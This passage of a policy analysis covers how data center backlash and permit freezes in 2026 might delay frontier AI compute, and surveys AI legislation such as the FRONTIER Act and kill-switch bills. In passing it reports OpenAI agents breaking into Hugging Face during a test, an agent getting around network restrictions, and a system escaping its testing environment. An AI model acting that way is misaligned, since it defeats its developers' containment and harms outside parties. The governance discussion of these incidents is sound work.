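Developers can also train larger models without more sites. According to Epoch AI's breakdown, cited in Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, frontier training runs since 2018 have each year used about 1.7 times as many chips as the year before, lasted about 1.5 times as long, and run on chips about 1.4 times as fast. A shortage of sites mainly limits the number of chips. A developer could run the chips it has for eight months instead of four, though the model would arrive four months later. It could also put newer chips in its existing buildings, since chips do about a third more work per unit of energy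 each year.

But frontier developers may be more exposed than other users of data centers, because they want the largest campuses, and many of those are in Texas. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two under way there, the 1,820-megawatt Stargate Frontier and Nexus Hubbard, which is planned at 6,400 megawatts and is mostly for Anthropic. Losing Nexus Hubbard would matter far more to training than losing a dozen ordinary data centers.

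### How much capacity is at risk

The most alarming figures appeared in Axios the morning after the elections. *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake* (Curi, 2026) reported that Texas accounts for 41% of new US capacity in 2028, and that nearly two-thirds of that year's capacity could face delays. Curi credited the Texas figure to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centers, but gave no source for the two-thirds figure.

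SemiAnalysis's own figures are lower. Three days earlier, *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) forecast that the United States would add 62.2 gigawatts in 2028, with close to 30% of it in Texas. The paper also examined 13 states that together accounted for 43.5 gigawatts. Texas makes up about 41% of that 13-state total, so Axios probably reported a share of the 13 states as a share of the country. The two-thirds figure may have the same flaw. States where at least one candidate for governor wanted a pause accounted for roughly 30 gigawatts, which is 69% of the 13-state total but 48% of the national one.

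Other estimates also come to about half. Doan, Ford and Eckhouse wrote in *AI data centre boom is set for upheaval after US midterm election* that half of proposed additions could face stricter local scrutiny. Goldman Sachs estimated that 45% of planned capacity was in states where Democrats were likely to add restrictions, according to Freedom Bunker's *Democrats Spent Year Demanding Data Center Moratoriums* (2026).

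Much less capacity than that is likely to be delayed. In September, SemiAnalysis checked every active moratorium against the projects it covered. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that moratorium areas contained about 21 gigawatts of planned capacity, of which only 2.3 gigawatts faced delay. A moratorium usually stops officials from accepting new applications, so it doesn't affect a project that already has its approvals, and a short one may end before a later project needs them. A city moratorium didn't apply to SpaceX's planned data center in Brownsville, Texas, because the city had removed the land from its limits.

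That audit left out the statewide Texas permit freeze, which began on September 21. *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026) reports that SemiAnalysis estimated after the elections that the results had delayed 5.8 gigawatts due between mid-2027 and mid-2028, with further delays later in 2028.

Texas then lifted the freeze on November 17, at Governor Greg Abbott's request. His successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new one from January 19 until the legislature passes protections for residents. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) estimates the new freeze would delay about 3 gigawatts if it lasted until September 2027, and over 10 gigawatts if it lasted another year. In the longer case, the country would have about 170 gigawatts at the end of 2029 instead of 177, a difference of three or four months at the pace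 of building Rystad expects by then. Some developers may file for permits early to avoid the freeze, which would reduce the delay.

Both firms agree that the capacity due in 2027 is fairly safe from the backlash. Barkin and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the capacity due that year in the top 20 states was already under construction. Rystad calculates that only 16% of the planned capacity it expects to be built still needs approval.

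### Delays that protesters didn't cause

Data centers often open late even where nobody objects to them. Rystad expects slow construction alone to push nearly a third of the capacity it forecasts for 2027 and 2028 past its planned year, far more than the pauses will.

Sightline Climate estimated that 30% to 50% of the data centers planned for 2026 would be late or never open, also mainly because of shortages of power and electrical equipment. Sims reports in *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* that developers had scheduled at least 16 gigawatts for the year but were building only about 5, and that construction typically takes 12 to 18 months.

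SemiAnalysis thinks this estimate is badly wrong. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) argues that Sightline took developers' announcements at face value and missed much of the construction. SemiAnalysis says the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 gigawatts. Its own forecasts for the end of 2026 had moved by less than 5% in six months. SemiAnalysis sells those forecasts, so it has an interest in discrediting rivals, but it checks sites against satellite images and local filings. The two firms may also be counting different projects. If a newcomer announces a huge campus with no customer or equipment and it fails to open, Sightline counts a delay, while SemiAnalysis never expected it to open.

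Even serious projects fall behind schedule for ordinary reasons. In New Jersey, a developer building for the cloud company Nebius promised 100 megawatts by the end of 2025 but had only about 25 running in mid-December, after suppliers delivered late and installing the cooling equipment took longer than constructing the building. At a site in Denton, Texas, bad weather and a redesign of Nvidia's hardware contributed to a delay.

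Electricity is the most persistent shortage. Semafor's *US data centers sit dark as electrification lags* (2025) describes a finished data center in Nvidia's hometown that had waited six years for power. By June 2026, large customers in Texas had asked to connect 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand. McEntush (2026) writes in *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait* that developers often file for several sites and build on one, so the grid operator can't tell which requests are real. He writes for Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders fund Leading the Future, but his account suggests that Texas would have needed some review even without angry voters.

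Sometimes the effects of opposition and shortages can't be separated. Oracle planned to power a campus in New Mexico called Project Jupiter with its own gas turbines. State regulators doubted that the turbines could stay below an emissions limit, received about 7,155 public comments and ordered a hearing. Oracle switched to cleaner fuel cells, but these still needed a new gas pipeline, and the state refused to let it cross public land. Federal regulators then opened a full review. SemiAnalysis moved its forecast for the first power from 2027 to 2029. Organised opponents were able to slow each step because the grid couldn't supply the site and Oracle needed so many permits.

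*Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) argues that memory and processors, rather than buildings, may become the main constraint on developers in 2027 and 2028. In that case, a delayed data center would do little to slow developers, because they wouldn't have had enough chips to fill it.

### How far behind would developers fall?

Delays in building computing capacity can set AI developers back by months. Suppose capacity was due to double in a year, from 1 to 2, but two-thirds of the additions slip past the end of the year, so it reaches only 1.33. On the original schedule it would have reached that level after five months, so developers end the year seven months behind.

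Researchers also keep finding algorithms that train equally good models with less computing. Suppose these improvements triple efficiency each year. Effective compute (hardware multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would have grown sixfold on schedule (2 × 3) but grows only fourfold (1.33 × 3). The delay in years is the logarithm of the ratio of planned to actual capacity, divided by the logarithm of planned yearly growth. Here that is ln(6 ÷ 4) ÷ ln(6), or 0.23 years, a little under three months.

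The calculation assumes that capacity grows at a steady percentage rate, that every developer loses the same share of it, and that nobody finds a replacement site. It also assumes that a gigawatt always provides the same amount of computing, that the share used for training stays constant, and that algorithms improve just as fast when computing is scarce. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time, starting from a capacity of 1.

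| Assumption | Capacity planned | Capacity reached | Hardware delay | Effective compute delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of additions slip | 2 | 1.33 | 7.0 months | 2.7 months |
| Half slip | 2 | 1.5 | 5.0 months | 1.9 months |
| 30% slip, about the share in Texas | 2 | 1.7 | 2.8 months | 1.1 months |
| 10% slip | 2 | 1.9 | 0.9 months | 0.3 months |
| Capacity would triple; two-thirds slip | 3 | 1.67 | 6.4 months | 3.2 months |
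| Capacity would grow 23%; two-thirds slip | 1.23 | 1.08 | 7.7 months | 1.2 months |
| Two-thirds slip; algorithms improve twofold instead of threefold | 2 | 1.33 | 7.0 months | 5.4 months |
| Two-thirds of additions never open, for two years | 4 | 2 | 12 months | 4.6 months |

The growth rate matters less than one might expect. A developer whose capacity tripled in a year, as OpenAI's roughly did in 2025, would fall 3.2 months behind. The 23% rate comes from a forecast by Bloom Energy, a maker of on-site power equipment, that US data center demand would rise from 80 gigawatts in 2025 to 150 in 2028 (Semafor, *US data center load set to double by 2028, report finds*, 2026). At that rate, algorithms account for most of the expected progress, so losing data centers sets a developer back less.

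The assumption about algorithms matters most. Researchers test new ideas by training many small models, so a shortage of computing power might slow their work. If it cut the yearly improvement in algorithms from threefold to twofold, the delay would double to more than five months. A shortage could also push researchers to look harder for ways to use less computing power.

The slowdown also depends on whether blocked projects open late or never. If two-thirds of each year's additions opened a year late, capacity would stay about seven months behind schedule however long this continued. If the same projects never opened, the gap would be 12 months after two years and keep growing.

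On current estimates, the 10% and 30% rows are the most realistic. SemiAnalysis's 5.8 gigawatts is a little over a tenth of what it had expected the country to add in those 12 months, and would delay effective compute by less than two weeks. A year without new capacity in Texas would delay it by about a month. A three-month delay would require long freezes in several large states at once, with no replacement sites elsewhere.

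### Where the computing could go

The delay would be shorter than in the table because developers would look for replacements. The easiest move is to another state. Gordon Johnson of GLJ Research told clients that Hinojosa's win put about 13 gigawatts in Texas at immediate risk. He expected projects with power but no state environmental permits to be delayed by 12 to 18 months, and those with neither to go to "Louisiana, Oklahoma or nowhere", as Doan and colleagues report.

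Developers can also move to new sites faster than before. SpaceX has built data centers in about five months, while most companies struggle to finish in 8 to 12, according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Could Match Google's 27-Year Data Center Buildout In 18 Months*. SpaceX also rents capacity to competitors. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX site with 220,000 Nvidia chips. A frontier developer that loses a site can therefore outbid other customers for an existing one, which may leave smaller companies short of capacity instead.

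Building abroad is a slower option. SemiAnalysis expects the world to add more than 50 gigawatts in 2027, about 38 of them in the United States, so other countries would have to build much faster to absorb a large American shortfall. Data centers also face opposition abroad. The Week's *Data centers* reports that Google had to stop work on two in Finland after a local outcry led to an environmental review.

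A developer that builds its own power plant can avoid waiting for the grid and some of the arguments about household bills. Bloom Energy forecasts that about a third of data centers will generate power on site by 2030, according to HPPR's *Texas forecast to be top market for data centers in two years* (2026). At its Colossus 2 complex, SpaceX has installed 89 gas turbines that can produce about 2.5 gigawatts. But emissions rules will eventually limit it to about half of that, and Mississippi lets it run the extra turbines only until July 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute than Google's entire lifetime*. Gas turbines need air permits, so the Texas freeze also stopped new private plants. About half of the state's planned data center capacity would generate its own power, according to Rystad.

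Developers could avoid some local officials by building on federal land, but how many is disputed. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites for private data centers, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Savannah River in South Carolina. Counties generally can't use zoning to stop the federal government from using its land, but states may be able to regulate a private company that builds there. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), the Supreme Court let California require a permit from a company mining in a national forest. The court said states could apply environmental rules on federal land but assumed they could not apply land-use planning. A governor could therefore argue that a data center on federal land still needs a state air or water permit. The federal government also owns only about 2% of Texas, where developers most need an alternative.

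After Hinojosa won, Elon Musk wrote that data centers in space were "looking pretty appealing right now", according to IBTimes UK's *Silicon Valley's Trump Gamble Explodes in Its Face*. Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis's founder, expects more than half of new computing capacity to go into orbit by 2040 but less than 1% in 2030, according to 龙's Chinese report *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场*. Even if Patel is right, orbital data centers won't help anyone who loses a Texas site in 2027.

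Developers could respond fastest to a computing shortfall by giving customers less computing than planned. Heffernan estimates that about two-thirds of AI computing in 2026 goes to running finished models. Suppose a developer with that split expected to double its capacity but reached only 1.33 times its current level. It could still double its computing for research and training by holding customers' computing at today's level. With the same shortfall, a developer that splits its capacity evenly, as OpenAI roughly did in 2025, would have to cut customers' computing by a third. Better algorithms would let either developer serve more people with the same chips, but both would still give up revenue they had counted on to pay for the next data center.

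### How investors and lenders have reacted

Investors reacted to the elections the next day. Shares in the cloud company CoreWeave fell 9.9%, and those in Modine, which makes cooling equipment, fell 21.4%. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft rose by between 1.4% and 6.7%, according to The Daily Upside's *The Lone Star State of Data Centers After Historic Texas Midterms*. Investors may have expected existing data centers to become more valuable if rivals couldn't build new ones. The fall widened on Thursday, when Freedom Bunker reported that the Nasdaq was down more than 5% by midday. Zeitlin, in *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers*, reports that since the election Oracle had fallen 9% and Sterling Infrastructure, a Texas construction company, had fallen 32%.

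These prices reflect more than permits, because Democrats had also won Congress and could change taxes and technology policy. Analysts at Jefferies thought new Texas rules were more likely to raise costs than to remove much capacity.

MIT Technology Review reported that banks had already become choosier before the vote about which projects they backed. On November 13, SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of 2028 spending on AI chips by 28%, giving more weight to slower revenue growth at the frontier companies and tighter financing than to the elections. Falling prices explain much of the cut in later years, but for 2028 SemiAnalysis also lowered its forecast of the memory those chips need by 30%, a much larger reduction than the permit delays would cause. Local opposition might have contributed to lenders' caution, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

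New electricity rules could make data centers harder to finance for longer than any moratorium would. From January 2027, Virginia will require large users to sign 14-year contracts and post up to $1.5 million in collateral per megawatt, according to Rystad. A one-gigawatt campus could therefore need up to $1.5 billion in collateral. Microsoft can afford this, but a new developer without a customer probably can't. Frontier developers that rent from the largest cloud companies would lose little and might face less competition for power.

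OpenAI may already be adjusting its plans. Freedom Bunker says The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders had discussed resetting expectations for how much the company would build in 2027.

### Compared with the companies' own pauses

Frontier companies also slowed their own training in 2026, for reasons that had little to do with data centers. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28, as it described in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after an agent got around network restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause training of its most capable models until it had added safeguards.

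A two-week pause is about as long as the delay implied by SemiAnalysis's estimate of 5.8 gigawatts, and a pause of several weeks is close to the delay estimated for a lost year in Texas. But a pause immediately stops training at one company while its rivals continue. The company's new chips keep arriving during the pause, so it can use them afterwards to make up some of the lost time. The permit delays would affect many developers together, mostly from late 2027, and would leave all of them with fewer chips.

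OpenAI and Anthropic also chose what to stop, holding back the training they considered most dangerous while continuing other work. A developer that loses a data center has less computing power for all its work, including safety research, and decides for itself what to cut.

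## Which ways of governing frontier AI could a backlash open?

Several members of Congress want the government to have a say in what frontier developers train, and the backlash has made that more likely. Proposals for audits, incident reports and emergency powers are the most likely to become federal law. Proposed bans on superintelligence or on AI that improves itself have sponsors, but far too few votes to override a veto by President Trump. States can pass laws without his signature, but so far their laws mostly require developers to disclose risks.

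### How anger could lead to stronger rules

Public anger could help by making it easier for people who already have some leverage over AI companies to justify using it, by pushing the companies to make promises, and by slowing down projects that need official permission.

A backlash can help people challenge powerful companies. In the early twentieth century, American journalists sold papers by exposing the trusts, the business combinations that dominated industries such as oil. Their stories drew on public resentment and increased it, which made it easier for President Theodore Roosevelt to take on the trusts. Similarly, an engineer who knows that her employer has hidden a dangerous test result may be more willing to speak out if she expects the public to thank her. But she may care more about what her colleagues and friends think, and they could disapprove even if the public approves.

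A Utah race adds a little evidence that politicians can support AI regulation without losing their voters. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, that would have made frontier developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill failed. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a June primary with 69.5% of the vote. Local issues may explain his win, but opposing the White House on AI evidently didn't cost him the support of most Republican primary voters.

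Companies often respond to public hostility with promises. BP began calling itself "Beyond Petroleum" in 2001, and ExxonMobil published reports on its climate risks in 2018 after years of resisting investors who wanted them, but both kept selling oil. Such promises can calm the public without changing much, though they also give investors and regulators a standard to hold the company to. OpenAI made a promise of this kind after the elections, when it said it would pay for its data centers' electricity. Outsiders can check a promise about electricity bills more easily than one about safety, so a safety promise is worth much less unless a law requires the company to keep it.

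Public opposition is best at slowing things down. It helped defeat Trump's attempt to repeal the Affordable Care Act and helped stop an extension of the Keystone pipeline. But developers don't need a permit to train a model, so opposition could slow training directly only if a law first required someone's approval. Such a law would have to get through both houses of Congress and past the president, and every delay in that process helps developers.

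### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House on July 23, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

*Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes a proposal that would give larger companies more duties. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks by the time it deployed the model. A developer that had earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would also have to publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it was complying. One with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would need a government-licensed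 verification organisation, which could see its unredacted records at any time.

The bill's strongest measure is an emergency power that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable with a fresh finding. An order would also cover later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid it by copying the model's abilities into a new one. Each violation could cost $10 million a day.

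Together, the two orders could delay a model by about four and a half months. OpenAI's pause in August lasted only two weeks, and fights over data centers will probably delay the whole industry by only a few weeks. The model's developer could keep working on its other models during the delay to this one.

However, only the Secretary could issue these orders. A verification organisation that found an imminent danger would have to report it within 72 hours but couldn't stop the training, and no other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds. The verifiers would also apply a loose standard. They would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and a developer that expects its next model to cure diseases can claim enormous benefits.

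The July attack on Hugging Face shows how much would depend on the Secretary's judgment. OpenAI would probably have had to report it as a loss of control. But to suspend the model, the Secretary would have had to decide that agents capable of breaking into one company could also cause mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage.

In November Trahan outlined a stronger version of the bill. It would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, apparently without waiting for an emergency, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). States could keep their own stricter laws, which the original bill would largely override. Lau and colleagues report that she also wants audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. By the end of November, Obernolte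 had not agreed to the changes and Trahan had not published the full text.

### Bans, charters and kill switches

Other members of Congress want to go further. The table draws on the law firm Crowell & Moring's survey of the bills, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026); Broadband Breakfast; and a Washington Examiner report reprinted in VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley*.

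| Proposal | Sponsors | Effect on a developer | When the limit would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Reps. Ted Lieu (D) and Nathaniel Moran (R) | Must be able to shut down its systems, and must slow or stop them if ordered to after an incident | Permanent duty |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sen. Bernie Sanders (I) and Rep. Greg Casar (D) | Can't release superintelligence; must pause advanced development | The pause ends once a federal agency exists to protect the public |
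| Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | Rep. Ro Khanna (D) | Can't build models capable of recursive self-improvement; employees could face criminal penalties | Once federal safeguards are in place |
| AI Under Control framework | Sen.-elect Abdul El-Sayed (D) | Can't build superintelligence or use recursive self-improvement | No end stated |
| National AI Charter Act (framework) | Rep. Pramila Jayapal (D) | Needs a federal charter; can't own both computing infrastructure and the AI that runs on it | Permanent, with renewal every 10 years |
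| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Sanders and Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (D) | Can't get new data centers | Lasts while Congress works on AI rules |
| Data center moratorium (no bill yet) | Sen. Josh Hawley (R) | Can't get new data centers | Once Congress guarantees that data centers won't raise electricity rates |

The effect of the Sanders-Casar ban would depend heavily on its definition of superintelligence. Crowell & Moring list several criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without authorisation, and keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. OpenAI's agents seem to have met the second criterion in July. The ban could apply to existing models if meeting one criterion were enough, but if a system had to meet all of them, a developer could argue for years that its newest model fell just short.

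Limits on self-improvement would affect a company's daily work more than a ban on releases would. Engineers at frontier companies already use AI to write code and run experiments, and it is hard to say when this help becomes self-improvement. Officials could learn from Trahan's audits where to draw that line before they had to enforce it. Khanna's plan could give employees more reason to refuse a dangerous order, because they could go to prison for deploying an unauthorised system or disabling its safeguards.

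Jayapal's charter comes closest to the licence that every nuclear reactor needed. Congress would have to approve the charter of any company worth $1 billion or more, so every frontier developer would depend on a vote that its opponents could try to block. High-risk systems would also undergo tests in isolated government facilities before release.

The Kill Switch Act is less drastic and has a Republican co-sponsor, but it might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill applies to systems a company offers to others, and to incidents outside structured testing. The July attack began during a test of an unreleased OpenAI model.

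Hawley became the first Republican senator to back a national data center moratorium on November 11, when he listed it among the things his party should do before it lost control of the Senate. Developers couldn't avoid a national moratorium by moving to another state, though they could still build abroad. But Hawley's moratorium would end once Congress protected electricity customers, even if companies hadn't changed how they train or test AI. The bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez does connect its moratorium to rules for AI.

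### The votes to override a veto

Congress can override a veto if two-thirds of the members voting in each house agree. If everyone votes, that means 290 of 435 in the House and 67 of 100 in the Senate. Democrats will have at least 259 and 56, so even if all of them voted to override, they would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues' totals leave out three House seats, so the number of House Republicans needed could fall to 28. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Democrats will need four Republican senators even to send a bill to the president.

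Nobody has found as many Republicans who support a ban or a national halt. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) names two other Republican senators who might work with Hawley. Roger Marshall of Kansas supports local moratoriums, and Jon Husted of Ohio, who wanted data centers to pay for their own power, has since lost his seat. Matt Hasan, an economist, told Newsweek that a coalition demanding accountability is not the same as one prepared to stop construction nationally. Some conservatives are openly hostile to a national moratorium. Townhall's *Republican Senator Josh Hawley Has Called for a Nationwide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) accuses Hawley of giving up long-term growth for short-term political gain.

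Republicans have been more willing to support milder bills. On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance one that would speed up permits for power plants and make large data centers pay more for grid upgrades. That margin is enough to override a veto, but The Standard's *US Congress gets first post-'Blue Wave' crack at data centers* reports that Trump had endorsed the bill, so these senators weren't defying him. Trump warned that China would take any data center Americans don't want, and he would almost certainly veto a national moratorium.

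Trump's response to the FRONTIER Act is harder to predict. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats as the bill's first sponsors, and the bill had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November. In March the White House asked Congress for a single "minimally burdensome" national standard. The original bill would give Trump one national standard for the risks it covers, though perhaps not one as light as he wants. Trahan's new version would let states keep stricter rules, which removes Trump's best reason to sign it and may lose her Obernolte's support. Democrats may still prefer to wait for a stronger bill, since they will control both houses from January.

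Lawmakers could avoid a separate veto fight by adding a measure to a bill that Trump needs. House leaders of both parties already support adding limits on chip sales to China to the annual defence bill. Their support followed a scandal over the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia rather than a public backlash, but a safety measure with enough support could take the same route.

Congressional committees can also investigate companies without the president's approval. From January, Democrats could demand testimony and internal safety records, and they have promised to look into how AI companies disclose incidents. This could give the public a much better idea of what happens during training. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions, so several committees may question the same executives about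 different things.

### What states can do without Congress

Three states already have laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as the FRONTIER Act. The California law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and it protects employees who disclose safety concerns. New York's RAISE Act requires similar disclosures and sets up an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator. From 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits of whether developers follow their own safeguards.

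These laws have effects outside the states that passed them, because anyone can read a safety plan published for California. But none seems to let officials halt a training run. Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the laws in New York and Illinois, which may explain both why the laws passed and why they don't require more. OpenAI's Chris Lehane calls this approach "reverse federalism", in which similar state laws create a national standard before Congress acts.

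The backlash could give state legislators enough support to write the next AI laws without AI companies' agreement. Democrats gained full control of six more states in November and won attorney general's offices in five, including Texas. A state might, for example, require independent testing before a developer could offer a new frontier model to its residents. Training the model elsewhere wouldn't exempt the developer. It could withhold the model from that state, but it would lose far more revenue by doing so in California than in Utah.

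Republican states may act too. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah's next session, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He thinks the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave matters such as fraud and children's safety to the states, so he would presumably give up much of his bill if Congress passed a good law.

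State AI laws could end up in court, since Trump has ordered the Justice Department to challenge them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that federal attempts to override those laws over the past year have relied on executive action rather than a statute.

### Public pressure or security incidents?

Some frontier companies accepted limits in 2026 that no law required. On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first of these, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. On September 29 Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the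 White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so nobody can enforce it in court.

Security incidents explain the companies' pauses, and probably Amodei's essay, better than public pressure does. The pauses began after the attack on Hugging Face and applied to the kinds of training that had gone wrong or seemed most likely to. A company that mainly wanted to please voters would have offered something on electricity bills or jobs, as OpenAI did two days after the elections. Poll results on the pace of AI had also barely changed by September. Anthropic had other motives too, since it was already funding candidates who wanted stronger safeguards when the attack happened.

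Public pressure probably had more to do with the accord. Axios reported in mid-September that Trump had rejected guardrails for AI, saying that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail it needed. Two weeks later, with his party heading for heavy losses, he signed an agreement on outside auditors. He may have wanted to appear to be acting on AI before the vote. Still, the accord covers how companies control their systems, which fits the incidents much better than it fits voters' complaints about data centers.

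Members of Congress were working on their bills before anyone outside the companies knew about the attack. Obernolte and Trahan had released a forerunner of the FRONTIER Act in June. A draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the attack. This timing may be why the bill would not clearly have covered the attack.

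The attack did give the sponsors a strong argument. In a statement published by Rep. Trahan's office, Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, cited an AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that same week. Trahan later urged Congress to act "before the next major incident", according to Capitol Releases, an archive of congressional press releases. Neither quotation mentions angry voters, but politicians rarely admit that voter anger motivates them. A serious incident while voters were thinking about something else would better test whether public pressure is necessary.

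### Did voters ask for limits on AI research?

Voters in November mostly asked for limits on data centers, and many of the Democrats' first bills since the elections have a similar focus. American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026) counts at least a dozen members of Congress who have proposed or endorsed bans on data centers on public land. Representative Greg Landsman of Ohio plans a "mega" bill on electricity costs, water use and secret agreements with officials, according to Saxena's *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress* (2026). Citing the election results as a mandate to suspend training runs would overstate what voters asked for.

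But large majorities, including many Republicans, have told pollsters they want independent testing and slower development. Few people rank such rules among their priorities, which leaves politicians fairly free to decide the details. Some winning candidates also connected the backlash to frontier development. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, campaigned mainly against local data centers but also called for a pause on AI development.

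The reply is good enough for audits and incident reports, which would place no noticeable burden on voters. It is weaker for a long halt to frontier training, because voters might stop supporting one if prices rose or China took the lead. Politicians can also drop a measure without much risk if few voters care strongly about it. If Congress deals with electricity bills first, as seems likely, the anger that created an opportunity for the safety bills could fade before those bills come to a vote.

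## Which ways of governing frontier AI could a backlash close?

Public anger could leave frontier AI harder to govern if politicians relieve it by acting only on electricity bills. Congress may have started to do this. The first big law it passed after the elections raises power costs for new data centers and makes them easier to build, but does not regulate the training of AI models. The anger could also break up the bipartisan deals that any federal AI law will need before 2029, and give companies more reason to seek protection from hostile states. It might even lead companies to reserve their best models for internal use, though that is mostly conjecture.

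### Laws about electricity bills

In September 2026 the House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* (2026). POWER's *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge* explains that the bill would require state regulators to consider charging data centers of 100 megawatts or more for all the grid upgrades they need. The regulators would have two years to decide and could say no, so the bill itself would not force data centers to pay for anything. Analysts cited in Howland's *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (2026) expected it to "largely reinforce" a change that states were already making.

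Trump signed a stronger law, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, on December 3. Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026) sets out the data center rules in the September draft. When a data center of 20 megawatts or more connects to the grid, the utility can't charge other customers for any cost that arises only because of it, even if the data center later stops buying power. States can also charge data centers more than other industries. But the ban on passing on costs covers only new connections, so a household whose bill rose because of an existing data center may get nothing back. Regulators could also take until mid-2029 to finish a related federal rule on transmission charges.

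The cost rules are also a small part of the law. In KIOS's *House sends sweeping permitting bill that's split environmentalists to Trump's desk* (2026), Christy Goldfuss of the Natural Resources Defense Council, which opposed the bill, says the provisions on data center costs and faster transmission lines make up about a quarter of it. Most of the rest speeds up federal approval of energy and infrastructure projects. Down To Earth's *US House passes bill to fast-track energy projects, limit environmental scrutiny* (2026) describes a two-year timeline for major environmental reviews and a 150-day window for many lawsuits.

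Another provision makes it harder for courts and future administrations to change a project after its approval. A later government might therefore have less power than before the elections to stop a data center that has federal permits. *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth, renewable energy* (Blum, 2026) calls the law "very much a data center bill", because electricity is the main obstacle to building data centers.

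None of the data center rules in the September draft concerns how companies train, test or release models. The closest is a requirement to report data centers' electricity demand, which might help officials find the largest ones.

The writer Andy Masley worries about advanced AI but defends data centers against environmental claims he considers false. He fears that a politician who backs a data center moratorium may convince voters that she has done something about AI. A second AI law, with rules for frontier models, might then seem unnecessary. A law on electricity bills could have the same effect. Senator Hawley said his national moratorium should end once Congress guaranteed that data centers wouldn't raise electricity rates, and Trump can now claim that Congress has done so.

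But the new law may not calm people much. WXXI News' *Senate passes bipartisan energy bill amid environmental concerns* (2026) reports that electricity prices rose by more than 6% in the past year and 39% in five years. The law can't quickly reverse that, so on Wlezien's thermostat model, demand for further rules should continue. Democrats who voted against the law can also keep campaigning on the issue. Mother Jones' *Congress passes massive and controversial energy permitting bill* (2026) quotes Senator Ed Markey calling the law a "greased-up slip n' slide" for data center permits.

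Passing the law in December might even help AI safety bills. Hannah Safford of the Federation of American Scientists, who supported the law, told KIOS that permitting had taken up Congress's attention for at least four years and that Congress has limited time. The new Congress has one less energy bill to debate, but it will lose the time this frees up if Democrats spend 2027 on another.

### AI as a party issue

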